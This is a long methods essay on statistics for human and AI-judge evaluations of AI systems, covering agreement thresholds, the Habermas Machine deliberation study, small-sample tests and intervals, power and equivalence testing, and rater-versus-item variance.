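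The 80% threshold removes the hard cases, which makes a perfect match less impressive. The raters agreed only slightly better than chance overall, and Liang and colleagues do not report how many replies met the threshold. Some would have met it by chance. If ten people answered by tossing coins, at least eight would give the same answer 11% of the time, or on about three replies out of 30.

Items that are easy for people also tend to be easy for AI. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had three trained coders and 13 language models classify texts from 14 political science studies. The models disagreed more, with the coders and with one another, on the texts that divided the coders. Dropping contested items therefore removes many that a model would have labeled differently from people. Nakamura and colleagues point out that a mismatch on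 a contested item may mean that the model is wrong, the human label is wrong, or the text has more than one defensible reading.

The share of items an agreement filter removes varies widely. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) sorted the items in three software datasets by how closely people's ratings agreed. In one dataset, six people scored 400 commit messages, the short notes in which programmers describe a change to their code. Only 34 messages (8.5%) received the same score from all six people for how well they described the change. In another dataset, three people scored each summary of a piece of code, and the share of unanimous items ranged from 30% to 64%, depending on the quality being rated and the programming language.

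Panel size accounts for some of this difference. On a yes-or-no question, three raters answering by coin toss would all agree 25% of the time, and nine raters would all agree 0.4% of the time. He et al. found almost no unanimous items in a dataset with nine raters, so they defined high consensus there as five of the nine giving the middle score. "High consensus" can therefore mean unanimity in one dataset and a bare majority in another.

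Selecting the contested items causes a different distortion. These items are chosen because the human raters disagreed about them, so those raters are bound to look inconsistent, whereas the AI judge played no part in the selection. This could explain why AI judges seemed to outperform people on commit messages and code summaries that had divided the raters. He et al. tested this explanation by leaving out one human rater, sorting the items by the remaining ratings, and treating the omitted rater as the judge. On contested code summaries, that rater gained the same apparent advantage that GPT-4-turbo had shown in judging how adequately a summary covered the code.

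High-consensus items still make a good minimum test, because an AI judge that fails on replies nearly everyone agrees on is unfit for the job. They can't show how the judge would do on items with less agreement. For that, researchers can report results at each level of consensus, as He and colleagues recommend, or compare the judge with individual raters, as in the alternative annotator test.

In the follow-up by Liang and colleagues, a majority rule had a similar effect without removing any items. They showed 300 people the AI judge's assessments and reasoning, with ten people assigned to each of 30 replies. Individual participants agreed with the judge 89% to 96% of the time, but majority votes agreed with it 100% of the time for all four faults. The 100% figure adds almost no information, because if each person independently had an 89% chance of agreeing, at least six of ten would agree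 on all 30 replies 93% of the time. The individual rates are more useful, although Liang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the judge's reasoning probably swayed the participants.

### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to help people with opposing political views find common ground, and chose endorsement as its goal. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses the predicted rankings to run a simulated election and shows the group the winner. The members write criticisms, and the system produces a revised statement in the same way.

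Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, recruited 75 groups of six to compare the system with human mediators. One randomly chosen member of each group acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for every statement that the group preferred to the machine's. The other members saw one statement from each source and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. A model that allowed for repeated judgements estimated the probability of preferring the machine's statement at 57.5%, with an interval from 53.5% to 61.4%. The right benchmark for a choice between two statements is 50%, so the machine's lead is convincing but modest.

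The 56% is a share of comparisons, not of people, though Zaghouani (2026) writes in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI statements. Groups typically discussed three questions, so suppose ten people make three comparisons each and choose the AI statement in 17 of the 30, or 57%. If seven people chose it twice and three chose it once, 70% of the people chose it in most of their comparisons. If four chose it every time, five chose it once and one never did, only 40% chose it in most of their comparisons.

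People can prefer one statement to another without agreeing with either, so Tessler and colleagues also asked participants whether they personally agreed with each statement, on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The machine's statements were rated higher, with an odds ratio of 1.36, meaning that the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were 1.36 times as high for them as for the human-written statements. If half the ratings of human-written statements were "agree" or better, for example, about 58% of the machine's would be. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but their advantage in agreement remained after an adjustment for length.

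Participants also gave their positions on the issues before and after the discussions. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement within a group as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group of five scores 20 points if it splits three to two and 60 if it splits four to one. The average rose by about eight points after discussions through the machine, but not in groups that only read one another's opinions. In one set of groups, the share with unanimous agreement rose from 23% to 39%. This index is a kind of threshold, because it counts mild and strong agreement alike. In groups of five, the average would rise by eight points if one person joined the majority in one of every five groups and nobody else changed sides.

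A machine built to win approval could favor the majority in the statements it writes. Tessler and colleagues tested for this by placing each opinion and statement on a numerical scale between the two sides of an issue. Dissenters made up 29% of a group on average. Their views received a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, which was more than their share of the group. However, outside readers saw no significant difference between the machine's statements and the human ones in whether they included the minority view, and they rated the machine's as better at capturing the majority view.

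Critics object that endorsement captures too little of deliberation, however researchers count it. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that deliberation requires people to give reasons to one another and reconsider what they want. Participants here wrote and voted alone. In Palomo Hernández's view, the machine's legitimacy depends entirely on producing an agreement from preferences that are taken as given, so a discussion that ended in honest deadlock would count as a failure. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, likewise questions what sort of agreement an artificial consensus generator can produce.

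Some of the machine's designers reply in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They agree that good deliberation has many aspects, and say the original design deliberately set aside the substance of opinions to focus on combining them fairly. They use "common ground" to mean what people accept for the sake of a discussion, which need not be what they deeply believe. A statement can also record where a group disagrees and so prepare for a vote or a negotiation. They cite surveys in which participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt pressured to adopt a view. They concede that maximising endorsement in very large groups could lead to short, bland statements.

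This reply is a stronger answer to the charge that the machine forces people into a false consensus than to the charge about measurement. If people endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, a group that is still divided could rate it as highly as a group that has settled its dispute, so high endorsement no longer shows agreement on the issue. The survey answers and the changes in position help distinguish the two cases, which is a reason to collect more than endorsement ratings. None of these measures shows whether participants gave better reasons or learned anything true.

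### When a threshold is justified

A threshold is justified when someone has to make a yes-or-no decision. The Habermas Machine needs a voting rule because it has to show the group a particular statement. A housing association has to adopt or reject its garden rules, and its constitution may require the support of two-thirds of the tenants. A company has to release a system or hold it back. A study that only aims to describe what people think of a system involves no such decision, so its result is the share of people who hold each view.

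The majority threshold should suit the decision and the harm that a wrong decision could do. If an editor checks each answer before publication, the vote on each answer is what matters. If a clinic can only buy the whole system or none of it, the pass rate of single answers matters less than the harm that the worst answers could do. Seven of 12 votes may be enough to accept a recipe, but a single well-founded objection from a pharmacist could be enough to block advice about medicines that the other 11 raters liked. Researchers should fix the threshold, the tie rule and the number of raters before they see any votes. The share of a panel that approves an answer is only an estimate of the share in the population, so an answer just above the threshold in one panel could easily fall below it in another.

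A study with a good threshold can still report the full distribution, which takes only a few lines. For the adviser, the researchers could write that raters cast 156 of 240 votes in favour, and that 13 answers received 9 of 12 votes, four received 6 and three received 5. They could then add that 13 of the 20 answers passed because they received more than half the votes. Readers who prefer another rule can apply it themselves. For ratings on a scale, the equivalent is the share of ratings at each point, which Tessler and colleagues plotted for both kinds of statement.

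The researchers should also report how many answers each rater endorsed, since the votes per answer don't show this. The same votes could have come from 12 raters who endorsed 13 answers each, or from eight who endorsed 16 each and four who endorsed 7 each. In the second case, a third of the panel rejected most of the advice.

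## How much a small sample can show

Even a full report of the votes describes only the 12 people who cast them. The strength of any claim about other people depends on how many independent judgments the study collected. Judgments are independent when one neither influences nor helps to predict another. The 240 votes on single answers aren't independent, because each rater cast 20 of them. The calculations below therefore use the 12 final verdicts, one from each rater, of which 8 endorsed the adviser.

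### The exact binomial test

If the population were evenly split, all 4,096 possible sequences of 12 yes-or-no answers would be equally likely. In 794 of them, 8 or more people say yes, so the p-value given earlier is 794/4,096, or 0.19. That figure counts only results in the adviser's favour. Researchers who would also have reported 8 rejections as a finding need a two-sided test, which counts both extremes and doubles the p-value to 0.39. For a null hypothesis other than an even split, the formula used earlier for majority votes gives the probabilities, with p set to the share being tested.

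In an exact binomial test against a 50% rate, 9 endorsements out of 12 give a two-sided p-value of 0.15 and 10 give 0.04, so at least 10 are needed to get below 0.05. The test is called "exact" because it calculates the p-value directly from binomial probabilities, whereas many common tests approximate them with a bell curve that fits small counts badly. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses the exact version to compare two models on the cases where only one of them is right, because some of its subsets contain few such cases.

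### Wilson intervals

For yes-or-no answers, a good choice of confidence interval is the Wilson interval, which *CogniLoad* (2025) uses for the error bars on its reasoning benchmark:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the share of the sample that said yes, n is the number of people, and z sets the confidence level (1.96 for 95%). For 8 out of 12, the numerator is 0.667 + 0.160 ± 0.311 and the denominator is 1.320, so the interval runs from 39% to 86%. Its midpoint is 63%, below the observed 67%, because the formula pulls the estimate toward 50%, much as if two more people had said yes and two more had said no. This effect shrinks as the sample grows.

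Textbooks usually begin with the simpler Wald interval, p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). For 8 out of 12 it gives 40% to 93%. For 11 out of 12 its upper end is 107%, and for 12 out of 12 it has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that everyone would say yes. The problem persists in somewhat larger samples. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that finds 88% of 30 cases, for which the Wald interval is 76% to 99.6% and the Wilson interval is 72% to 95.5%.

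The Wald interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of large samples approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that methods based on this theorem perform very poorly in small evaluations of language models, usually because their error bars are much too narrow. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true share at least 95% of the time, whatever that share is, but it is usually wider than necessary. For the adviser, it runs from 35% to 90%.

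### When nothing goes wrong

Small samples are especially weak evidence that something is rare. Suppose that 12 people each follow one piece of advice from an AI system and none of them comes to harm. If the advice harmed a share r of the people who followed it, the chance of seeing 12 unharmed people would be (1 − r)¹². This chance falls to 5% only when r reaches 22%, so finding no harm among 12 people is compatible with advice that harms more than one person in five.

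When no events occur, this upper limit is approximately 3/n. The approximation gives 25% for 12 people and becomes more accurate as n grows. To bring the limit down to 1%, the researchers would need about 300 people and no cases of harm. Few papers report an upper limit when they observe no events, but *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), which is about showing users the evidence behind AI output, notes that 0 out of 15 has an upper limit of about 20%.

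### Power analysis by simulation

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, brought power analysis to the attention of natural language processing, where few people were using it. They recommend simulation, because it works even for designs that have no simple formula:

1. Choose a sample size, a statistical test and a plausible true effect, for example that 65% of people prefer system B to system A.
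2. Have a computer draw a random sample of that size from the imagined population.
3. Run the test on the sample and record whether the result is significant and in the right direction.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The share of successful repetitions is the power.

In this example, power is about 30% with 25 people and over 80% with 100. By convention, 80% is the minimum for an adequate study. The table gives the same calculation for several true levels of approval, using a two-sided exact test against an even split.

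| True share who would say yes | 12 people (10 must say yes) | 25 people (18 must say yes) | 100 people (61 must say yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 4% | 6% | 13% |
| 65% | 15% | 31% | 83% |
| 80% | 56% | 89% | over 99% |
| 90% | 89% | over 99% | over 99% |

If 65% of the population would endorse the adviser, a study with 12 raters will fail to detect this about 85% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take about 90 raters. Adding one rater can reduce power. With 13 raters, significance requires 11 endorsements, and power drops from 15% to 11%.

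Choosing the effect size to assume in a power calculation is difficult because nobody knows the true effect. Card and colleagues advise computing power for a range of values, as in the table, and drawing on earlier studies where they exist. They also warn against calculating power afterwards from the observed effect. That calculation only restates the p-value, so a non-significant result will always appear to come from a study with low power.

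For ratings on a scale, the simulation has to include the difference between the two systems, and also how much outputs vary in quality, how much raters vary in strictness, and how much they differ in which system they favour. Card and colleagues estimated these sources of variation from several large public datasets and simulated typical studies. With 3 raters and 100 items, the most common design at the EMNLP conference in 2019, a study had adequate power only if the systems differed by at least a fifth of the length of the scale. On a five-point scale that is 0.8 points, a big improvement for a new system. Even when they assumed unusually little variation, a study needed 10 or more raters for each of 100 items to detect a difference of 0.2 points.

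These thresholds depend on the datasets and text generators available at the time, so a researcher today should redo the simulation with newer data. The general conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers, but the survey by Mei and colleagues showed that research practice still doesn't reflect it.

### Errors of magnitude and sign

Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. With 12 raters, a favourable result is significant only if at least 83% of them endorse the adviser. If the true figure is 65%, every such result overstates it by at least 18 percentage points, even in a careful study, and significant favourable results would average 86%. With 25 raters the minimum overstatement is 7 points. With 100 raters a significant result need not overstate the true figure, because 61 endorsements are enough.

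*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) describes two kinds of error that follow from this. A magnitude (type M) error is an overestimate of an effect's size. Its measure is the exaggeration ratio, the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. If the effect is the adviser's lead over an even split, the true effect is 15 points and the average significant estimate is 36, a ratio of 2.4. A sign (type S) error is a significant result in the wrong direction. With a true share of 65%, fewer than 1 in 100 significant results would show a majority against the adviser, but with a true share of 55%, about 1 in 6 would.

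Both errors shrink as power rises. For normally distributed estimates, Gelman and Carlin calculate an average exaggeration of only 12% at 80% power, with almost no sign errors. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%, and sign errors when it is below about 10%.

Whether a sample is small therefore depends on the size of the effect. One of their examples is a study of almost 3,000 people which reported that very attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter. Most known influences on the sex ratio shift it by about one point or less. If the true difference were one point, a statistically significant result from a study of this size would exaggerate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time. A comparison of two chatbots that differ only slightly could have the same problem even with thousands of ratings.

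*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* disputes the usefulness of these measures for designing studies and interpreting results. Each calculation requires an assumed true effect, and a sceptic who assumes a small enough one can make almost any finding look unreliable. The article instead favours testing whether an effect exceeds a minimum size that matters, while controlling the usual rate of false positives. This is good advice for planning a study. For the adviser, though, the sample size alone still shows that a significant result will be 83% or more.

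### Advice for samples under 100

Arawjo compared many intervals and statistical tests on simulated data to find which are reliable in small AI evaluations. The simulations covered yes-or-no results, continuous scores with fixed limits, and five-point ratings. Arawjo judged intervals mainly by coverage, the share of simulated studies in which a 95% interval contained the true value. The recommended methods are the defaults in evalstats, a free Python package.

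| Type of result | Interval for one system | Interval for the difference between two systems | Test of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Wilson | Bonett–Price | McNemar (mid-p) |
| Continuous score | Logit-t | Logit-t | Wilcoxon signed-rank |
| Five-point rating | Logit-t | Normal–inverse-gamma | Wilcoxon signed-rank |

The last two columns apply when both systems are evaluated with the same items or the same people. The Bonett–Price interval is a corrected form of the Wald interval for paired results. The mid-p version of McNemar's test counts only half the probability of the observed result, which makes it less conservative than the exact test. The logit-t interval applies the usual formula for a mean after transforming a limited scale, such as 0 to 1, into an unlimited one, so the interval stays within the original scale's limits. The normal–inverse-gamma interval is Bayesian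 and combines the data with a weak starting assumption about the average and spread of the differences. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size and checks whether the large ones tend to favour the same system.

The bootstrap is especially risky with small samples. To compute a bootstrap interval, a researcher draws many new samples at random from the data, with replacement, and records how much the result varies among them. Many guides recommend this method because it seems to assume little, but a small sample may not contain the variety that exists in the population. If all 12 raters say yes, every new sample will also be unanimous, and the interval will have no width.

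In Arawjo's simulations of yes-or-no results with a sample of 15, the standard 95% bootstrap interval contained the true value 69% of the time, compared with 96% for the Wilson interval and 99% for Clopper–Pearson. The simulations included success rates as extreme as 2% and 98%, where the bootstrap performs especially poorly. On samples of 15 drawn from real benchmark results, the bootstrap interval contained the true value 86% of the time, still well below 95%. A variant called the smooth bootstrap remained reliable for scores and ratings, but its intervals became wider than necessary as samples grew.

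Arawjo wrote eight prompts for a small language model that sorts customer-support requests, and scored all eight on 120 requests to find the best. Anyone who tested the prompts on 20 of these requests and chose the top scorer would pick an inferior prompt 43% of the time. In one such test, the two leading prompts each got 65% right, with a correct interval of 43% to 82%, and the worst got 35%, with a correct interval of 18% to 57%. After a correction for 28 comparisons, a test with 20 requests could rule out the worst prompt only 3% of the time. With 80 requests, it could do so 97% of the time.

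The evalstats package reports no statistics for samples smaller than 15, including the adviser's 12 verdicts. This minimum is a cautious rule of thumb, which Arawjo describes as only loosely based on the simulations. The exact binomial test is valid for any sample size, and the simulations support the Wilson interval for samples of about 10 or more. The interval from 39% to 86% is therefore sound, but it is too wide for most decisions.

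### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

Lakens notes in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often wrongly take a non-significant result to mean there is no effect. This mistake is most serious in safety studies, where "we found no significant harm" is easily misread as "it does no harm".

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI system had extracted from news articles about science. Of these answers, 30% were wrong. One group had the full article to check against, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had another model's explanation of the answer. Their judgements were correct 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8% of the time. The p-value for the difference among the three groups was 0.08. The researchers write in their discussion that the shorter aids saved time without reducing accuracy.

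The data don't support so firm a statement. With the explanations, people made errors on 19% of answers instead of 14%, an increase of about a third. The published statistics imply that accuracy fell by between about 1 and 9 percentage points, before any allowance for comparing three groups. Irons and colleagues also emphasise that people with the explanations were much worse at spotting wrong answers, a significant difference. These people accepted nearly every answer, so they did better on the correct ones, which offset much of the harm in the overall figure.

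Researchers who want to show that two things are practically the same need an equivalence test. They first set a margin based on the smallest difference that matters. As FORRT's *Equivalence Testing* explains, the null hypothesis is that the true difference lies outside this margin, and two one-sided tests check whether it can be rejected in each direction. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the researchers can conclude that any difference is too small to matter. They can get the same result by checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.

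Suppose a housing association wants to know whether tenants like AI-drafted garden rules as much as rules drafted by a person, and treats 10 percentage points as the smallest difference in approval that matters. It shows each draft to a different group of 12 tenants, and 8 in each group approve. The observed difference is zero, but the 90% confidence interval extends about 30 points in either direction, so the study doesn't demonstrate equivalence. If both drafts really had 65% approval, the association would need about 390 tenants in each group to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it.

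Whether a study shows equivalence depends on the margin, so researchers have to justify it. A company that chose a margin of 35 points could claim to have proved equivalence with data from its 24 tenants.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025. Participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance on tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

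The trial found no significant benefit (p = 0.76). The estimated ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This is good evidence against a threefold increase in success, but it is compatible with either a doubling or a fall to a quarter. If a safety agency had set its margin at a doubling, the trial could not have shown that the true effect was smaller, because even the 90% interval extends past 2.

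Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without language models and 40% with them, slightly more than a doubling. The trial did not rule out a relative increase of that size. However, the planned absolute gain of 22 percentage points is implausible, because the counts imply that the success rate with language models was between 10 points lower and 7 points higher than without them. The absolute difference shows how many extra novices would have succeeded under these conditions, but someone estimating the effect in a setting where more people succeed may need the ratio.

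The interval was wide mainly because the work proved much harder than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested. With so few successes, the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% to detect a tripling. Hong and colleagues calculated these figures after the trial, but they used hypothetical effects and the internet group's success rate, which avoids the circular reasoning of calculating power from the observed effect.

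Other results in the trial suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 69% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without (p = 0.059). A larger share of the language-model group also reached 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability of some benefit.

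According to the abstract, the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures, which is reasonable if "substantially" means threefold. The trial does not support the stronger conclusion that AI made no difference. It was also a superiority trial, designed to show a benefit if there was one. A trial meant to reassure regulators would have set the largest increase they could accept and recruited enough people to rule it out.

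### When a small study is enough

A small study can detect a large effect. If 90% of the population would endorse a system, a study with 12 raters has 89% power to show that a majority would, and its estimate can be at most 10 percentage points too high. Small studies are useful for finding out whether a new interface fails badly or clearly succeeds, but they are poor at detecting the small differences between most competing systems.

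A single case can also establish that something is possible. In the biology trial, nine novices completed the core tasks without a teacher, which shows that some beginners can, however the comparison between the groups is interpreted. One case can likewise show that a system has a fault, but finding no faults is much weaker evidence that there are none, because a small sample can easily miss a rare one. In a sample of 12 people, a fault that affects 20% of users has a 93% chance of appearing at least once, while one that affects 5% has only a 46% chance.

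Sometimes a sample is small because few qualified people exist. If a hospital has 20 heart surgeons and 12 of them judge a planning tool, the sample covers most of the people a claim about that hospital's surgeons describes. When researchers draw the 12 at random, a standard correction for small populations multiplies the margin of error by √((20 − 12)/(20 − 1)), or 0.65. If all 20 take part, a claim about them has no sampling error. The correction doesn't apply to a claim about heart surgeons everywhere. When experts are scarce, researchers can also get more information from each one by asking for detailed ratings or explanations of objections instead of a yes-or-no vote.

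Combining several small studies can give a precise estimate, but only if researchers publish all of them. When journals prefer significant results, most published estimates are exaggerated, and averaging them does not remove the exaggeration. Card and colleagues looked for this pattern in 2019 conference papers by checking whether smaller studies reported larger effects. They found a slight tendency in that direction but could not distinguish it from chance.

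A pilot study can show that raters misunderstand a question, that a task takes twice as long as expected, or that almost nobody can finish it. Hong and colleagues concluded from their own experience that a pilot may need to be fairly large to reveal this last problem. Pilots are a poor guide to the size of an effect, and Gelman and Carlin warn against planning a study around a pilot's estimate, because the pilots that lead to further work tend to be those with favorable results. Suppose the adviser's researchers take their 67% endorsement at face value and recruit about 70 people, which would give them 80% power to confirm it. If the true share is 55%, which is well inside their interval, the study will have only about 12% power, and they would have needed nearly 800 people to reach 80%.

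## Counting raters and items

If the 240 votes on the adviser's single answers were independent, the 95% interval around the 65% approval rate would run from 59% to 71%. The real interval is wider, because only 12 people cast the votes and they judged only 20 answers. Some people approve of most things they read, so a rater who has endorsed 15 answers out of 16 will probably endorse the next one. Some answers are also better than others, so if 11 raters have endorsed an answer, the twelfth probably will too. Votes that help predict one another carry some of the same information, so the effective sample size, which is the number of independent votes that would give an equally precise estimate, is smaller than 240.

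### A model of the votes

Count a yes as 1 and a no as 0. A simple model splits the vote of rater i on item j into four parts:

voteᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ

The average endorsement rate is μ. The rater effect aᵢ is how much more likely rater i is than average to say yes, and the item effect bⱼ is how much more popular answer j is than average. The residual eᵢⱼ is everything else, including rater i's particular reaction to answer j. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) applies the same model to film ratings, where each viewer rates many films and many viewers rate each film.

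If the three effects are independent and R raters all judge the same I items, the variance of the mean endorsement rate is:

Var(mean) = σ²(rater)/R + σ²(item)/I + σ²(residual)/(R × I)

Only the residual variance shrinks with the total number of votes. The rater variance shrinks with the number of raters, and the item variance with the number of items.

When 65% of votes are yes, a single vote has a variance of 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. Suppose that 20% of this variance lies between raters, 10% between items and 70% in the residual. With 12 raters, 20 items and 240 votes, the variance of the mean is then 0.2275 × (0.20/12 + 0.10/20 + 0.70/240), or about 0.2275 × 0.0246. The variance would be 0.2275/n with n independent votes, so the 240 votes give about as much precision as 1/0.0246 ≈ 41 independent ones. The standard error rises from 3.1 percentage points, which assumes independent votes, to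 7.5, and the interval widens to about 50–80%.

If the only variance is between raters (20%) and residual (80%), the votes are equivalent to 50 independent votes. Adding 20 answers would raise this only to 55, and no number of answers could raise it above 12/0.20 = 60. Adding 12 raters would double it to 100.

In the survey by Mei and colleagues, the median study had 3 raters and 170 items. If all three raters judged every item, and the variance divided as in the adviser example, their 510 judgements would provide less information than 15 independent ones.

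### Which population each source of variance represents

To generalise a result to other people and other answers, researchers must account for variance between raters and between items. If they make a narrower claim, they can leave out one of these variance terms by treating the raters or the items as fixed, which means that the claim concerns only the ones in the study. Raters or items treated as random represent a larger population.

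| The claim covers | Independent votes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Other people and other answers | 41 | 50–80% |
| Other people, but only these 20 answers | 51 | 52–78% |
| Only these 12 people, but other answers | 126 | 57–73% |

A company could honestly report the last row if its 12 in-house lawyers will be the adviser's only users, but it needs the first row if it plans to offer the adviser to the public.

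The same choice arises when the raters are language models. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on scoring how appropriately language learners phrase things, uses three AI models as raters. Its main reliability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1, is 0.93 if the three models are treated as a sample of capable models in general and 0.98 if they are treated as the only raters of interest. According to the tutorial, the higher figure supports only a claim about those three models, and reports should state which claim they make.

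### Estimating the variances

Researchers can estimate the rater, answer and residual variances from the study's votes if they record who cast each one. Suppose eight of the adviser's raters endorsed 16 answers each and the other four endorsed 7 each. An analysis of variance would then attribute 17% of the variance to raters, 2% to answers and 81% to the residual, making the 240 votes equivalent to about 53 independent votes. If all 12 raters endorsed 13 answers each, the estimated rater variance would be zero and the votes would be equivalent to nearly 240 independent votes.

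As a simple check that doesn't require modeling the separate votes, researchers can calculate one endorsement rate per rater and treat the 12 rates as the data. In the eight-and-four pattern, an ordinary t-interval for their mean runs from 51% to 79%. This method accounts for differences between raters but treats the 20 answers as fixed.

A mixed-effects model handles raters and items together. "Mixed" means that it combines fixed quantities, such as the average difference between two systems, with random effects for raters and items. For yes-or-no votes the usual form is logistic:

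log(P/(1 − P)) = β + aᵢ + bⱼ

P is the probability that rater i endorses item j, and β sets the overall level. The software estimates how much the rater and item effects vary and uses this in the standard errors. It can also handle missing votes and raters who judged different numbers of items. It reports variance shares on the log-odds scale, where they tend to be larger than the shares of the raw 0-or-1 votes, so researchers shouldn't use them directly in the formula for the mean.

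A model that compares two systems also needs random effects for how the difference between them varies across raters and across requests. If the same 12 people also judged an older adviser's answers to the same 20 requests, a lenient rater would be lenient to both advisers, and the leniency would cancel out. Differences in preference would remain, because some raters may like the new adviser much better and others slightly worse. Leaving out these random effects amounts to assuming that all raters have the same preference, and usually makes the interval for the difference too narrow.

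No model can precisely estimate how much raters vary from only a handful of them. If rater effects are normally distributed, the true variance of 12 raters' endorsement rates could plausibly be from half to nearly three times the estimate. With three raters, the range is from about a quarter to 40 times. Software sometimes estimates the rater variance as exactly zero, which makes the confidence interval almost as narrow as one that ignores differences between raters. Researchers can partly correct for having few raters by using the t-distribution, which multiplies the standard error by 2.20 for 12 raters and 4.30 for three, instead of the normal distribution's 1.96. They can also fit a Bayesian model that draws on earlier studies of how much raters vary.

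### Resampling in two directions

The ordinary bootstrap draws ratings one at a time, as if they were independent. Owen calculated the resulting error for the Netflix data, a set of about 100 million film ratings. On average, a rating is one of about 56,200 for the same film and one of about 646 by the same viewer. The ordinary bootstrap therefore understates the variance due to films by a factor of about 56,200 and the variance due to viewers by a factor of about 646.

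Owen's alternative draws raters and items separately, with replacement, and keeps the drawn raters' votes on the drawn items. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains that if a draw includes one rater twice and one item three times, that rater's vote on that item appears six times. Researchers repeat the draw thousands of times to see how much the result varies.

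The method is not exact, and no resampling method of this general kind can be. Owen and Eckles (2012) explain in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* that it normally overstates the variance of a mean slightly, and by at most a factor of about three when nearly all the variance is residual. They consider this far better than understating the variance by a factor of thousands, and they extend the approach to data with three or more sources of dependence.

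These reassuring results are for large datasets, and the mathematical guarantee in *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) also applies as the number of clusters (here, raters and items) grows. With few raters, two-way resampling can instead understate the variance, because three people can't show how much a fourth might differ from them, and resampling them more times doesn't add that information. Under the variance shares assumed for the adviser, two-way resampling would on average overstate the variance by about 14% with 12 raters and 20 items, but understate it by about 30% with 3 raters and 170 items.

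### Dividing a budget

Suppose that researchers can afford 240 judgements. If all raters judge the same items, the most precise estimate of the mean comes from this number of raters:

R = √(240 × rater share / item share)

With the adviser's assumed shares of 20% and 10%, the formula gives about 22 raters with 11 answers each. Other tasks need fewer raters and more responses. When people scored the learners' responses in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, 62% of the variance was between responses, 10% was between raters and 28% was residual. Those shares give about six raters and 40 responses.

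The table shows how many independent judgements 240 collected ones would be worth for the purpose of estimating an average.

| Design | Raters 20%, items 10% | Raters 10%, items 62% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 raters, all judging the same 40 items | 26 | 30 |
| 12 raters, all judging the same 20 items | 41 | 25 |
| 24 raters, all judging the same 10 items | 47 | 15 |
| 12 raters, each judging 20 different items | 50 | 81 |
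| 60 raters, each judging 4 of the same 20 items | 89 | 30 |

The last two designs show that raters don't all have to judge the same items. Sixty people who judge four answers each still provide 12 votes per answer, and they represent the public much better than 12 people do. However, researchers have to recruit and instruct every new rater, and a person who sees only four answers has little time to learn the task. If no two people judge the same item, researchers also can't measure agreement.

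### Simulations of the trade-off

A group from the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research has studied this trade-off for a different kind of evaluation, in which people label texts, for example as toxic or harmless, and researchers test which of two models comes closer to those labels. Few datasets have enough labels per text to try out many designs, so the group simulated labels for the people and both models. The human labels resemble a real dataset, model A's labels follow the same pattern, and model B's have added errors. A good design should show that A is better.

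Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, fitted their simulator to datasets that included 107,620 social media comments rated for toxicity and 3,057 tweets rated for offensiveness, with five raters per text. For many measures, even 5 to 10 ratings per item were too few. With 1,000 items, a significant difference in mean absolute error (the average gap between a model's rating and the people's average rating) required at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in total, which is far more than most studies collect.

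Adding items helped more than adding raters when the measure was the share of items on which A came closer than B. If A is off by 0.10 on an item and B by 0.12, more raters will make both numbers more precise but usually won't change which is smaller, while a new item adds another comparison. For mean absolute error, every gain in precision affects the result, so more raters helped, in some cases up to about 100 per item.

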